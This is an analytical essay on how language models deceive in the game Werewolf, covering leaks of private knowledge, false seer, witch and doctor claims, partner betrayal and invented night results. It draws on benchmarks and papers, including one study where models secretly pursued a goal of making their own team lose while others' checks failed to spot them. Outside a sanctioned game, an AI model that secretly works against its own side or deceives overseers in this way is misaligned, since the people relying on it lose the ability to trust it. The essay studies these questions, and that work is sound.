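Foaster's version has no doctor, and a night passes without a death only when the witch uses her healing potion. In the morning the players hear only that nobody died. A villager can work out that the witch saved someone the werewolves attacked and has no healing potion left. He can also assume that the target was innocent, since werewolves have little reason to attack each other. But only the werewolves and the witch know who the target was. If the werewolves chose at random among the four players on the village side, a plain villager should give a 25% chance that they attacked him and 15% to each of the other five players.

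In one game, a GPT-5 player stays within these limits. It tells the others that the witch has probably used her healing potion, so the village probably won't get another save and the day's vote matters a lot. It doesn't guess whom she saved.

Bob, a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Pro, argued that the witch's rescue strongly suggests that the target is "town", the players' word for the Village team. Any villager could have said that. But Bob then added, "We now know that was Diana", and concluded that Diana was town. Both statements were true, but Bob knew the target from the werewolves' night discussion, and a villager had no way of knowing it. Foaster thinks Bob made the slip to look well informed.

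The villagers were GPT-5 models. Their mayor, Mona, listed Bob among her top suspects, quoted Bob's words back, and pointed out that the target's name was not public. She said the line could be a misreading or a slip, and asked Bob whether it was a mistake. Bob couldn't recover, and the village voted it out and won.

Kimi-K2 made a similar error while trying to sound like an analyst. Playing a werewolf called Hugo, it asked why the werewolves had targeted Alice, who had been "relatively quiet", and began to draw conclusions about their strategy. Hugo presented the choice of Alice as a fact, though it would have been harmless as a guess. Alice, a villager, asked how Hugo knew, since nobody had said it publicly and only the werewolves and the witch could have known. Hugo answered by claiming to be the witch.

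GPT-OSS-120B, a smaller model from OpenAI, said repeatedly while playing a werewolf that the witch had saved the mayor. When three villagers asked for its source, it said it had been guessing. The villagers might have accepted a guess the first time, but after such certainty it sounded like an excuse, and they turned against the player.

### How much a slip proves

Only the two werewolves and the witch know the target of a failed attack. If all three were equally likely to reveal it, the odds would be 2 to 1 that a player who did was a werewolf. The odds are higher if the witch is careful to say nothing, but models playing the witch don't always do so.

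In another of Foaster's games, Kimi-K2 played Oscar, who was both witch and mayor. In his first speech, Oscar announced that the witch had saved Katia. Katia, the seer, had checked Oscar and told everyone that he was the witch, which explained how he knew about the save. Oscar denied being the witch and argued that a real witch would never reveal whom she had saved. A villager pointed out that Oscar had done exactly that, and concluded that his knowledge came from the werewolves. The village voted Oscar out.

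A villager's false memory can also look like a werewolf's slip, as with the imaginary observations of the GPT-3.5 villagers. Among such players, an impossible remark is weak evidence that the speaker is a werewolf. It is better evidence among stronger models, which make fewer of these errors. Mona's question to Bob was a sensible way to tell a false memory from a slip.

Some slips probably go unnoticed. Foaster quotes a GPT-OSS werewolf as saying that the witch saved Alice quickly and that another player stayed "oddly calm". Unless somebody had already named the rescued player in public, this is as much a slip as Bob's, but Foaster presents it as a vague accusation that the villagers dismissed for lack of evidence. According to Foaster, Gemini 2.5 Pro's habit of asserting such facts can even succeed against less analytical opponents, who accept them as good information.

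A count of the werewolves caught by a slip would therefore depend heavily on who was listening. Foaster doesn't give one, and it chose its examples to illustrate each model's style. They come from models released in 2025 or earlier, so they show how slips happen but not how often today's models make them. Foaster also compares two versions of Kimi-K2 and finds that the later one still leaks private information, especially when strong opponents press it.

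Some models plan what to say if nobody dies in the night. In one night discussion that Foaster prints, a werewolf decides to attribute such a night to a cautious witch or to werewolves who were afraid to attack, rather than treat it as a confirmed rescue. The second explanation can't be true under Foaster's published rules, because only a rescue prevents a death. Still, unlike the werewolves who slipped, this one had noticed in advance that talking about a night without a death is risky.

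### Voting against a partner

Werewolves also have to hide that they are a team, and their votes can reveal it even when their speeches don't. Before the first night, a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote privately that it would vote for its "werewolf ally" as mayor. The two werewolves were the only ones who voted for that candidate, and Foaster reports that this happened in most of the model's games. Two GPT-OSS werewolves gave themselves away by defending themselves in nearly the same words.

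Similar wording is less reliable evidence than matching votes, because one model plays all the villagers in these games and innocent players can sound alike too. A Gemini 2.5 Pro werewolf once persuaded the village that three players who had made the same point were a suspicious bloc, and the village voted out one of them, the seer.

A werewolf can hide its link to a partner by voting against them. The models' private reasoning shows that at least some of these votes are deliberate, and not a result of the model forgetting who its partner is. In one game the village had almost unanimously turned on Oscar, this time a werewolf played by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its partner Grace wrote that Oscar was a "fellow werewolf", that a single vote wouldn't save him, and that voting with the majority would protect its own cover. Grace then voted against Oscar, without having to say anything false. Oscar's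 role became public after the vote, so everyone could see that Grace had voted against a werewolf. The same vote would earn less trust in a game where roles stay hidden.

A werewolf who is about to be voted out can help its partner pass as a villager. In a Kimi-K2 game, Mona was certain to lose the vote, so she voted for her own partner, reasoning that the village would wonder why a werewolf had done so. The partner voted for Mona to look decisive and to distance itself from her. Each had planned its vote privately, and the two plans fit together.

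The later version of Kimi-K2 relies mainly on betraying its partner. Its predecessor would gamble on a false role claim, as Hugo did, but the newer model rarely makes claims that others can disprove. Once the village seems to be settling on its partner, it joins or leads the vote against that player, then uses the trust it gains to steer later votes. Its werewolf rating is 1172, against 1168 for the earlier version, so the change of style brought no clear gain.

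A slip can also lead a werewolf to sacrifice its partner. When a werewolf played by Qwen3 revealed that it knew the night's target, its partner called this a "massive red flag" and named the werewolf as the top suspect with 70% confidence, knowing the accusation was true. Foaster thinks such a quick betrayal could itself look suspicious.

Other models sometimes see through the trick. In one game, Grok-4 played the witch, with one poison potion left and one werewolf already out. The remaining suspect, Oscar, had strongly supported the vote against that werewolf. An innocent player could have done the same, so this vote alone couldn't show whether Oscar was a werewolf. Grok-4 also considered the earlier election for mayor, in which Oscar and the werewolf had voted for each other. It reasoned that Oscar had later turned on the werewolf to gain trust, poisoned him, and won the game for the village.

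## False claims to be the seer, witch or doctor

A werewolf posing as a villager can do little but deny the accusation when the seer names him. If he claims to be the seer, witch or doctor, he gives the village a competing story to consider, but the player who really has that role knows he is lying. The claim tends to work when that player is dead, stays silent or is hard to believe.

### What a believed seer is worth

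*Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) starts from a simplified game in which only the real seer may claim to be the seer. Under this "honesty rule", everyone believes a seer who comes forward. The village votes out each werewolf he names, then chooses at random among the players he hasn't cleared. The werewolves kill him the next night and then target the players he has cleared. The seer's main problem is when to come forward, since werewolves who kill at random may kill him before he shares what he knows.

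A werewolf whom the seer names in this game will almost certainly be eliminated. Wang describes one way to escape without lying, but it works only when there are as many werewolves as other players at the vote. The werewolves all vote for the same innocent player, which forces a tie that is broken at random. The named werewolf then has an even chance of surviving, but everyone can tell from the votes who the werewolves are.

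Wang also cites a 2008 result by Braverman and colleagues on how many werewolves make a fair game. Without a seer, the two sides have comparable chances when the number of werewolves is roughly proportional to the square root of the number of players. With a seer, the werewolves need to be a fixed share of the players, which is far more in a large game. Yao and colleagues later corrected the argument. If the werewolves never dispute what the seer says, the village keeps all of this advantage.

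### Werewolves who never claim a power role

Researchers use the term "stealth werewolf" for a werewolf who always poses as a plain villager. Wang reports that Bi and colleagues calculated an equilibrium for this strategy in 2016, under certain limitations, and judged the strategy poor. In their calculation, the seer reveals his role on the first day and the doctor never does. With the usual number of werewolves, the village then wins more than half of its games.

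That result doesn't directly show that false claims work better, because no werewolf in the calculation makes one. The argument is that a popular game is probably close to even, so werewolves who win less than half the time must be missing a better strategy, which is plausible but not proven. The limits on the village's play matter less, since a village with more options could only do better.

Experiments with game-playing programs are also inconclusive. Ito and Grimbergen (2017), in *Research into a Werewolf Game AI*, gave werewolf agents tactics taken from human play. Posing as a villager left the agents' win rate unchanged, while drawing the village's votes onto themselves raised it by 5%. Ito and Grimbergen caution that an unchanged win rate doesn't prove the villager claim useless. Nagayama, Abe and colleagues (2019), in *Strategies for an Autonomous Agent Playing the "Werewolf game"*,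 still thought stealth worth developing and set out to build a stealth werewolf using logs of 431 games from the bulletin board Werewolf BBS.

GPT-5, the highest-rated werewolf in Foaster's benchmark, never falsely claims a power role in the published examples. In one game it ran for mayor on a platform that included "no premature claims", supposedly to protect the power roles, though such a rule also keeps the seer from reporting a werewolf. In another game, two GPT-5 werewolves persuaded the village to vote out a cautious seer for being noncommittal. Werewolves have little need to impersonate the seer if they can keep him quiet and then get him voted out for it.

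### How far to believe a lone claim

Suppose the true seer claims the role on the first day with probability s, and the werewolves put up one false seer with probability f. If the two decisions are independent and the village hears exactly one claim, the probability that it is true is

s(1 − f) / (s(1 − f) + f(1 − s))

The numerator is the chance that only the seer claims the role, and the denominator is the chance that either the seer or a werewolf claims it, but not both. With s = 0.5 and f = 0.2, 100 games would on average include 40 with only a true claim, 10 with only a false one, 10 with both and 40 with neither. A lone claim is then true in 40 of 50 cases, a probability of 0.8. If the werewolves raise f to 0.5, the probability falls to 0.5.

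| Chance that the seer claims (s) | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 | f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

If the werewolves claim to be the seer as often as the real seer does, a lone claim is as likely to be false as true. If they claim more often than the seer does, the village does better to vote out a lone claimant than to follow him. Claiming every time is therefore a mistake for the werewolves unless the seer nearly always claims too.

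The formula assumes that the seer is alive, that no villager claims the role falsely, that the players know s and f, and that the content of the claim doesn't matter. It also ignores the order of speaking. A living seer who still has a turn can answer a false claim. Suppose he always does. In the seven-player game of Xu and colleagues, the werewolves kill one of five innocent players before the first discussion, so they kill the seer one time in five if the doctor doesn't protect him. A lone true claim then has probability 0.8 × s × (1 − f), and a lone false one 0.2 × f. With s and f both at 0.5, these come to 0.2 and 0.1, so a lone claim is true two times in three. The village can't rule out a false claim, because roles stay hidden after death in that version.

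The credibility of a seer claim also depends on the result it reports. On the first night of the same game, the seer checks one of six other players, two of whom are werewolves, so he has a one-in-three chance of finding a werewolf. If false seers always report a werewolf, a lone seer claim that names one is true with probability 0.57 at s = 0.5 and f = 0.2, rather than 0.8. A false seer can avoid this suspicion by sometimes clearing a player, but then needs another way to get an innocent player voted out.

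### Answering a claim with a claim

If the village trusts the only player claiming to be the seer, the werewolf he names will almost certainly be voted out. If that werewolf also claims to be the seer, a village that cannot tell the two apart has an even chance of believing the right one.

A careful villager could do slightly better by considering how likely each explanation is. Suppose six players are alive on the first day of the seven-player game, two of them werewolves. The first speaker claims to be the seer and accuses another player, who makes the same claim in reply. A real seer had a one-in-three chance of checking a werewolf, while a werewolf accusing an innocent player at random had a one-in-four chance of picking the seer. If true and false seers are equally likely to speak first, and accused werewolves always counter-claim, the first speaker is the real seer 57% of the time.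 If accused werewolves counter-claim only half the time, the figure falls to 40%, and the village should believe the accused player. A counter-claim is therefore more convincing when accused werewolves rarely make one.

Either figure is a great improvement for a werewolf who is about to be voted out anyway. The risk falls mainly on a partner who supports him.

On the second day of game 65 in Foaster's benchmark, Bob, a werewolf played by Grok-4, falsely claimed to be the seer. Eve, the real seer, played by GPT-OSS-120B, had just announced her role and correctly named him as a werewolf. Bob answered, "I am the actual Seer", and said he had checked Eve the night before and found she was a werewolf, which was why she was now accusing him. His partner Hugo said he trusted Bob's vision over Eve's "hasty accusation" and called for a vote against her. The only other villager left voted with the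 werewolves, and Eve was eliminated.

Foaster describes the counter-claim as turning a certain loss into a 50/50 chance. The loss wasn't quite certain, because Foaster's account implies that only four players were alive, and two werewolves voting together could have forced a tie. The villager also had enough evidence to do better than guess. Both werewolves were very probably still in the game, so two of Bob, Eve and Hugo were werewolves. Bob and Hugo were both trying to vote Eve out. If she was a werewolf, her own partner was trying to remove her when the werewolves needed to remove only one more innocent player. Only Bob and Hugo as partners fit what everyone had said, so Hugo's support, which won the vote, should also have shown the villager that they were the werewolves.

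The counter-claim worked because it needed to persuade only one player, GPT-OSS. Foaster writes that this model struggles to recover as a villager once it has accepted a wrong account. Foaster prints no private reasoning from Bob or Hugo, so it isn't clear whether they had planned the lie or Bob improvised it. In game 46, two Grok-4 werewolves defended each other in the same way against villagers played by Qwen3, but this failed. A villager pointed out that whenever one was questioned, the other defended them. The village voted out one, and the witch poisoned the other.

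### Claiming to be the witch or the doctor

Nobody had claimed to have checked Hugo, the Kimi-K2 werewolf who revealed that he knew Alice had been the night's target, but he had to explain how he knew. He said, "I am the Witch. I saved Alice last night." He added that he had kept quiet because claiming the role on the first day would make him a target.

In its private reasoning, the model calls this "my only play to survive". It writes that the claim explains the knowledge and that nobody can disprove it immediately. It predicts that the real witch may stay silent to avoid exposing herself. If she does speak, Hugo will accuse her of trying to eliminate him to save herself, which should create enough confusion to help him.

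This was a reasonable bet. The slip alone made the odds about 2 to 1 that Hugo was a werewolf. If a real witch would contradict a false claim half the time, her silence brings the odds down to even, and if she would always contradict it, her silence proves the claim true. According to Foaster, many players accepted Hugo's explanation and the village hesitated. Players did not give the same leeway to the GPT-OSS werewolf who said he had only been guessing.

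But Hugo had planned only for what the real witch might say. She knew he was lying because she had saved Alice herself. She still had her death potion, and Foaster reports that she eventually used it to end the deception. A real seer can only argue and vote against an impostor, but a witch with poison left can kill him without revealing her role or convincing anybody. The false witch claim is therefore much safer once the real witch is dead or has used both potions. Foaster describes Hugo's move in one place as turning a fatal error into an advantage and in another as a desperate recovery. The second description fits the outcome better, though the claim did gain him time.

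A false claim to be the doctor or guard carries less risk, because the real one can't kill the impostor. Werewolves also know whom the doctor protected when their attack fails, so an impostor can name the right person. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (2024), a study of how language models lead opinion in Werewolf, includes the log of a game in which a human player was the last werewolf alive. He attacked the village's elected sheriff on the second night, but the guard saved the sheriff. The next day, the real guard spoke first and didn't mention his role. The werewolf then claimed to be the guard and said that he had protected the sheriff. He kept up the claim and won the game. If the guard had claimed the save in his own speech, the werewolf could only have made a counter-claim.

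### Villages that distrust early claims

Models playing villagers can be so suspicious that they reject the real seer. In Foaster's game 154, nobody died on the first night, and Charlie, the real seer, announced his role the next day. Nina, a villager played by Kimi-K2, argued that "No real Seer throws away their life this early." When Charlie made a small slip in his wording, she treated it as proof that he was lying, and the village voted him out.

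Nina was assuming that s is close to zero. If seers claim on the first day one time in ten and werewolves one time in five, a lone claim is indeed more likely to be false, with a 0.31 probability of being true. Her mistake was to treat the claim as impossible for a real seer and to give no estimate of how often werewolves make it. Such distrust can also sustain itself, because a seer who expects the village to vote him out for claiming early has good reason to stay silent, which makes the early claims that do occur less credible.

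Bots in the Werewolf AGI-thon tournament had a similar bias. *Team 14 submission for Werewolf AGI-thon* describes a bot hard-coded to claim to be the seer whatever its real role. Each day it also accused a random player of being a werewolf. The entrant thought that constant lying was close to the best strategy in such a simple game. He also reasoned that, with two werewolves and one seer among the nine players, someone claiming to be the seer was twice as likely to be a werewolf as the seer. That holds if werewolves and seers make the claim equally often and ordinary villagers never do, but his own bot made it even as a villager.

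The other bots said that claiming seer early was suspicious, so the entrant added a line arguing that a seer should come forward to help find the werewolves. The other bots also objected when his bot stopped replying, so it began to explain that it could speak only once a day. When they found its claims abrupt, the entrant had a language model reword the scripted message to fit the conversation. He also made the bot vote with the majority after the others found its votes odd.

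The real seer sometimes claimed the role too. The bot replied that there were two seers who had verified each other, and later that the moderator had added a second one. The other bots often accepted this, and he concluded that they didn't know the game allowed only one seer. In one test game the real seer had correctly identified the bot as a werewolf and everyone was ready to vote it out, but after it told them about a second seer, they voted out somebody else. Players who know there is only one seer should conclude from this story that the speaker is a werewolf.

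By contrast, the entrant stopped having his bot claim to be the doctor. At first it made the claim whenever somebody had survived an attack, but the other players voted it out even when nobody else claimed the role.

In tests against the default bots, the bot's final version almost never lost a daytime vote. It came first in the preliminary tournament and fifth in the final one. The entrant noticed that the top teams' bots summarised what others said instead of passing the raw text to the language model, which removed much of his bot's misleading wording. These results come from one entrant's account, and he changed many things at once, so they don't show how much the seer claim contributed. They suggest that a false claim about the rules was at least as useful to the bot as a false claim about its role.

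### A second liar in the five-player contest

In the five-player AIWolf game, the werewolf has an ally, the possessed player, who can falsely claim to be the seer in the werewolf's place. This is less risky for their side than the werewolf making the claim. If the village votes out the possessed player on the first day, the werewolf needs to survive only one more vote, but if it votes out the werewolf, the game ends immediately.

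No one dies before the first discussion in this version, so the seer is certainly alive then, but both the werewolf and the possessed may falsely claim the role. Suppose the seer claims it with probability 0.5, the werewolf with probability 0.2 and the possessed with probability 0.5, all independently. If only one player claims to be the seer, the claim is true with probability 0.44, compared with 0.8 if only the werewolf could lie.

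Qi and Inaba built this expectation into their prompts. They tell their agents that if several players claim to be the seer, the false ones are very likely to be the werewolf or the possessed. They give their possessed agent a made-up check result to report, with the player and the verdict chosen at random. If every combination is equally likely, the result has a one in eight chance of accusing the werewolf, who is the agent's ally, and the same chance of clearing him. A possessed player can't avoid the risk of accusing the werewolf by choosing more carefully on the first morning, because he doesn't know who the werewolf is.

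Their werewolf doesn't claim to be the seer. Before its persuasive speeches, the model analyses the game as a werewolf and picks the player who threatens it most. In the printed example, this is a player trying to establish himself as the true seer. The speech prompt then includes this analysis, but tells the model that it is a "villager" and asks it to call for a vote against that player with a suitable reason, "even if it's a lie".

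Leaving the seer claim to the possessed is consistent with research on human players. In *Towards a Strategic Werewolf AI Based on Expert Strategies in Five-Player Werewolf*, Okada and Ito (2025) write that earlier work repeatedly identified openly claiming to be a villager as a hallmark of expert human play. They judge that attempts to build experts' strategies directly into agents have so far fallen short.

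### Teaching a model to impersonate the seer

Some models have falsely claimed to be the seer without being told to. When training their agents, Xu and colleagues prompted werewolves to play as a quiet follower, an "active contributor" who joins in the hunt for werewolves, or an "aggressive accuser" who creates chaos by accusing others. None of the prompts mentions claiming a power role, yet one of the candidate speeches printed in their paper was a false seer claim.

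Ye and colleagues deliberately taught their model, MaKTO (January 2025), to claim false roles. Its training data contains 372 questions and answers on advanced techniques, including advice from experienced players on how a werewolf can impersonate the seer and mislead the village. The model also learned from about 12,000 samples from expert players' annotated games.

One of the printed samples shows a false seer claim. In a nine-player game, two players died on the first night, and the sample's answer key gives their roles as seer and guard. The next day, one player claimed to be the witch and five claimed to be villagers. Player 7, a werewolf, spoke last and claimed to be the seer, saying that Player 5 was a werewolf. No one else had claimed to be the seer, so Player 7 could guess that the real one was dead, and even a living seer would have had no turn left to answer.

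According to the notes written for his vote, Player 7's claim to be the seer meant he had to vote for Player 5, because the village would stop trusting a seer who didn't vote for the werewolf he had found. In his speech he had also said that Player 6, his own partner, was probably a werewolf, which would make the two look less like a team.

A false claim can also restrict the claimant's teammates. In a seven-player game from the same data, Player 5, a werewolf, claimed to be the seer and reported Player 1 as a werewolf, but the village voted out Player 5. The werewolves then killed Player 1 that night, which exposed the lie. In the morning the guard pointed out that Player 1 must have been innocent, so Player 5 had lied about being the seer, and Player 3, who had supported him, was probably his partner.

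After learning from the experts, the model practised in games, and Ye and colleagues labelled its individual decisions as good or bad. They counted a werewolf's speech as good if the village didn't vote him out afterwards. A false seer claim could therefore count as good even if the werewolf's team later lost. GPT-4o or another strong model also checked whether speeches contradicted facts of the game that players could observe, so a consistent false claim could pass.

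Ye and colleagues noticed that models that only copied the experts or practised against themselves played well when two players claimed to be the seer, but much worse when only one did or more than three did. The paper gives no figures for this. A likely explanation is that experienced players usually produce two claims, one true and one false. With a lone claim, the model can't make the comparison it has practised. More than three claims in a nine-player game mean that all three werewolves are lying about being the seer, or that some villagers are, and experts would rarely play that way. One printed game followed the two-claim pattern. A seer played by MaKTO spoke first and told the village to vote for whichever werewolf claimed the role after him. A human werewolf did claim it, and the village voted out the real seer.

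Ye and colleagues responded by having the model practise with a mixture of other models, including GPT-4o. In a comparison of smaller versions, the model trained this way won 53% of its games on average, and one trained only against itself won 48%. Win rates depend on the whole game, so the difference doesn't show whether the model became better at judging unusual numbers of seer claims.

It is also unclear how much the lessons in impersonation helped. Ye and colleagues measured how well their werewolves deceived others by counting the mistakes GPT-4o villagers made over 50 games. The witch poisoned an innocent player in 48% of cases against MaKTO and 32% against the version trained only on expert data. But both versions had received the advice on impersonating the seer, and the paper's behavioural tables don't show how often either one claimed the role.

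## Invented investigation results and night events

A werewolf who claims to be the seer or the doctor has to say what he did at night, and the village can compare his account with what it knows. He knows which team everyone is on and whom his own team attacked, so most invented results fit the public record. He is more likely to be caught contradicting something he said the day before and has forgotten.

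### Checks that fit the record

The safest result for a false seer to report is "innocent" about a player who really is innocent, because no later event can contradict it. But a true result also helps the village. In an eight-player game with two werewolves, seven players are alive after the first killing. If the village trusts the false seer and votes at random among the other six, it has a one in six chance of voting out his partner. Once he has cleared one of the six, the chance is one in five, and it rises with each player he clears.

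A false "werewolf" result can get an innocent player eliminated, but the lie is exposed as soon as that player's role is revealed. If roles stay hidden, the werewolves still have to avoid killing the accused player at night, since everyone assumes a night victim was innocent. In the seven-player game that Ye and colleagues print, the guard caught the false seer this way.

When roles stay hidden, the village can also catch a false seer by counting, though often too late. Suppose he names two innocent players as werewolves in the eight-player game and the village votes both out. If the game continues, he must have lied, because voting out both werewolves would have won it for the village. But two killings and two wrong votes leave two werewolves and two villagers, so the werewolves have already won. The village can therefore use this argument only if the doctor has blocked an attack.

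A false seer also has to explain why it is still alive, since werewolves usually kill a seer who comes forward. In one example from Xu and colleagues, a werewolf speaks last, notices that nobody has claimed to be the seer, and says it checked Player 4, who is innocent, and found a werewolf. It adds that it hopes the doctor will protect it that night. A real seer would ask for the same thing, and the request gives the werewolf an excuse for surviving. If nobody dies, it can say the doctor may have saved it. If somebody else dies, it can say the werewolves may have expected the doctor to guard it. If the doctor can't protect the same player two nights in a row, the excuse is weaker after the second night.

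In some versions the seer learns a player's exact role, so a false seer has to invent one. *Even More Deception* (Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues, 2026) uses such a version, with eight players and roles that never become public. One seer in the paper, who has found a werewolf, plans in its private reasoning to make anyone else who claims to be the seer state the night of the check and the "literal role label". A werewolf can answer "Villager", which is true of four of the six innocent players. Of the other two, the seer already knows the werewolf is lying, and the doctor would have to reveal its own role to object.

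The demand could still expose a careless liar. In the same experiments, a werewolf accused by another player plans to claim to be the seer and say it checked the accuser and "found them suspicious". A check in this game reveals a player's role, so no seer could have received that result.

### A real seer who invents checks

Fauchard and colleagues mainly studied what happens when one player secretly pursues the wrong goal. They kept the player's role the same but gave the player one of three objectives: help its own team as usual, care only about surviving, or make its own team lose. They ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and objective, using four models (Qwen 3.5 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 mini). They also prevented the werewolves from killing this player on the first night.

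With normal objectives, the village won about 71% of games. A seer whose objective was to make its own team lose reduced the village's win rate the most, by as much as 57 percentage points. Such a seer is harder to expose than a werewolf posing as one because its role claim is true, and any other player who claims to be the seer is lying.

In one example, the hostile seer wants the doctor voted out. A villager called VR23 had died the night before, so the seer plans to say that it checked VR23 and found them innocent, then use the trust it gains to cast doubt on the doctor. The claimed result is almost certainly true, because werewolves rarely kill their own, but it gives the village no new information, whereas clearing a living player would narrow the search for the werewolves. The claim also lets the seer avoid reporting what it really found that night.

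A werewolf posing as the seer could also claim to have checked the night's victim, which gives the village a reason to distrust such reports. On the first night of an eight-player game, a real seer who checks someone at random has a one-in-seven chance of picking the victim. If half of all false seers claim to have checked the victim, and true and false seers come forward equally often, a player who reports such a check is the real seer only 22% of the time.

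Fauchard and colleagues print private reasoning from near the centre of each group of similar texts, so the example is probably not an outlier. But it is a single plan, printed without the speech that followed, and it doesn't show how often seers invented checks.

Fauchard and colleagues counted public reports by searching for typical phrases, and they warn that the resulting percentages are not exact. Seers with normal objectives said whom they had checked in 44% of their speeches, and hostile seers did so in 38%. Doctors with normal objectives named the players they had protected in 31% of their speeches, and hostile doctors did so in 30%. The figures don't separate true reports from invented ones, but they do suggest that a village couldn't spot a hostile doctor by how often it reports.

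Twice a day, the researchers also asked the other players whether anyone was secretly pursuing a goal that didn't match their role, and more than 90% of the answers were no. These answers don't show that the players believed the invented checks, because the question told them not to count werewolves who were playing normally. A player who thought the seer was lying could have taken it for a werewolf and still answered no.

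### Rescues that the werewolves can describe

A werewolf posing as the doctor has even better material, because the werewolves can infer from each failed attack whom the doctor protected. The impostor can therefore list the same rescues as the real doctor, provided that nobody else can prevent a killing.

After a killing, the werewolves know only that the doctor protected somebody else or nobody. A werewolf posing as the doctor can then claim to have protected almost any other player who was alive, and only the real doctor knows that this is false. Inventing a rescue or claiming to have survived an attack is riskier in a game with a witch who still has her healing potion, because she knows the real target.

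Villages sometimes ask players to announce their night actions in advance. In the experiments of Fauchard and colleagues, one werewolf planned to support this "verifiable test". The test is nearly useless when the announced action is protection, because a werewolf posing as the doctor can promise to protect a player, who then survives because the werewolves attack someone else. If a real doctor makes the promise, the werewolves also have reason to attack someone else, so the village sees the same result.

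A similar test for the witch is more useful because a werewolf can pass it only if his team gives up a killing. In the nine-player sample game from Ye and colleagues in which a werewolf claimed to be the seer after two deaths, Player 9, the real witch, said she had poisoned one player and still had her healing potion. She argued that a werewolf who made the same claim would have to ensure that nobody died the next night, or the village could vote him out.

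Player 4 objected that a witch who had already used her poison could no longer prove her role, and that a werewolf could now impersonate her without fear of being poisoned. He was right about that day's vote, because Player 9's test could not produce a result until the next morning.

### Game 74048843

*The Perfect Bluff*, a post by the pseudonymous blogger Yui (2026), describes a Kaggle Game Arena game in which a werewolf invented a doctor's complete record. The post links to a replay that includes the players' private reasoning. The werewolves were Taylor (Gemini 3 Pro) and Jamie (Claude Sonnet 4.5). Alex (Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning) was the seer, and Charlie (Claude Sonnet 4.5) was the doctor. The villagers were Quinn and Casey (both GPT-5.2) and Jordan and Kai (both Gemini 3 Flash). The doctor could not save the same player on consecutive nights. The village learned Alex's role when it voted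 him out.

On the first night Alex, the seer, checked Taylor and learned that Taylor was a werewolf. Alex kept both its role and the result secret and argued for removing Taylor based only on Taylor's behaviour. The village voted Alex out by seven to one and then learned Alex's role. Taylor quickly claimed that Alex could not have checked Taylor, or he "would have simply claimed Seer". Kai argued that Alex's role supported the accusation, but Taylor accused Kai of fabricating evidence, and the village voted Kai out.

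The werewolves killed Casey the next night, and the village, including Taylor, then voted out Jamie. On Day 4, Taylor faced Charlie, Quinn and Jordan, and voting Taylor out would end the game. Quinn proposed doing so, and the other two were leaning the same way. Taylor wrote privately that its only chance was a "high-stakes bluff". It then claimed to be the doctor and accounted for all four nights.

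| Night | What happened | Taylor's account | What the village could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The werewolves attacked Jordan and Charlie saved Jordan | "I saved Jordan" | Nobody died |
| 1 | An attack failed, evidently on Casey | Saved Casey | Nobody died |
| 2 | The werewolves killed Casey | Could not save Casey twice running | Casey's death and the rule |
| 3 | An attack failed, evidently on Quinn | Saved Quinn | Nobody died |

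Yui checks each entry and correctly finds that it matches the events. On the three nights without a death, though, almost any name would have matched, because everyone survived. Knowing the real targets helped Taylor mainly against Charlie, who had made the three rescues Taylor claimed and so could not dispute the names. Because Taylor had spoken first, a truthful list from Charlie would have sounded like a copy.

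Charlie knew only one thing about the doctor's choices that Taylor didn't, which was whom the doctor protected on Night 2, when Casey died. Taylor's list leaves this out, and in Yui's account nobody asks about it. Asking would have been a mild test at best, because Taylor could have named Jordan, for example, and only Charlie would have known that Taylor was guessing. But naming Quinn would have been a mistake, because Taylor claimed to have saved Quinn on Night 3.

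Charlie claimed to be the doctor immediately, but was ambiguous about the rule on consecutive saves when explaining Casey's death. Taylor attacked the wording, and Quinn found Taylor's version cleaner. Quinn and Taylor voted to eliminate Charlie, while Charlie and Jordan voted to eliminate Taylor. The vote tied, so nobody left the game. In private reasoning quoted in an earlier post by Yui (2026), Taylor attributed Quinn's belief to the inconsistencies in Charlie's story and decided to "solidify Quinn's support".

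That night Taylor attacked Jordan, and Charlie saved Jordan. The next day's vote was again 2–2. Taylor then attacked Jordan a second time, knowing that Charlie could not protect the same player again, and Jordan died. On Day 6, Taylor reversed the roles, claiming that it had saved Jordan once and that Charlie, the werewolf, had taken advantage of the rule. Quinn believed Taylor, reasoning that Charlie's story kept changing while Taylor's had stayed consistent for days, and voted out Charlie. That left one werewolf and one villager, so the werewolves won.

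### What Quinn could have worked out

Quinn was comparing how well the two stories held together, but other evidence pointed to Taylor. Alex, the seer, had spent the whole first day accusing Taylor. If a seer who finds a werewolf always accuses that player, and a seer who finds an innocent player accuses one of the other six at random, then Alex had an 11/42 chance of accusing Taylor if Taylor was the remaining werewolf, and a 4/42 chance if Charlie was. Starting from even odds, this gives a 73% probability that Taylor was the werewolf.

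Taylor replies that a seer with a result would have claimed the role, which weakens this evidence but doesn't reverse it. If half of all seers who find a werewolf would say so openly, the probability falls to 67%, and if all of them would, it is still 56%.

The attacks on Jordan were much stronger evidence. Taylor and Charlie agreed that the werewolf had attacked Jordan, Charlie's only supporter, on both of the last two nights. If Charlie had been the werewolf, killing Jordan would have left him facing two players who had each voted against him twice. He would have done far better to attack Quinn, because he and Jordan could then have voted Taylor out.

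Taylor, by contrast, had no other sensible target. Quinn supported Taylor, and killing Charlie would have proved Charlie innocent, because only one werewolf was left. Charlie came close to this argument in its last plea, pointing out that Jordan had voted for Taylor on both days, but it did not persuade Quinn.

Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, praises Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash for noticing when players' public claims don't fit their votes. Quinn applied a similar test to the two players' statements, and it favoured the liar. A liar with the right information can prepare a tidier account than a truthful player who explains things badly. Quinn would have learned more by asking which of the two benefited from each killing.

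Yui writes that no other game in the dataset of 31,479 showed a false doctor claim with a complete record like this one. Yui doesn't explain in the post how similar cases were searched for, so the claim is hard to assess. False rescue claims by werewolves are not unusual. The human player in *Helmsman of the Masses?* won by making one, though he needed to account for only one night. Grok-4's invented check of Eve, the real seer, also had to work for only one vote, whereas Taylor's story had to last three days.

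### Stories that change overnight

Some earlier agents couldn't keep up a false role for even two days. Xu and colleagues, who first described their agents in October 2023, report that a werewolf might claim to be the doctor on the first day and say on the second that it had no information from the night. A doctor always knows whom he chose to protect, so any player who remembers the first claim can see that one of the two statements is false.

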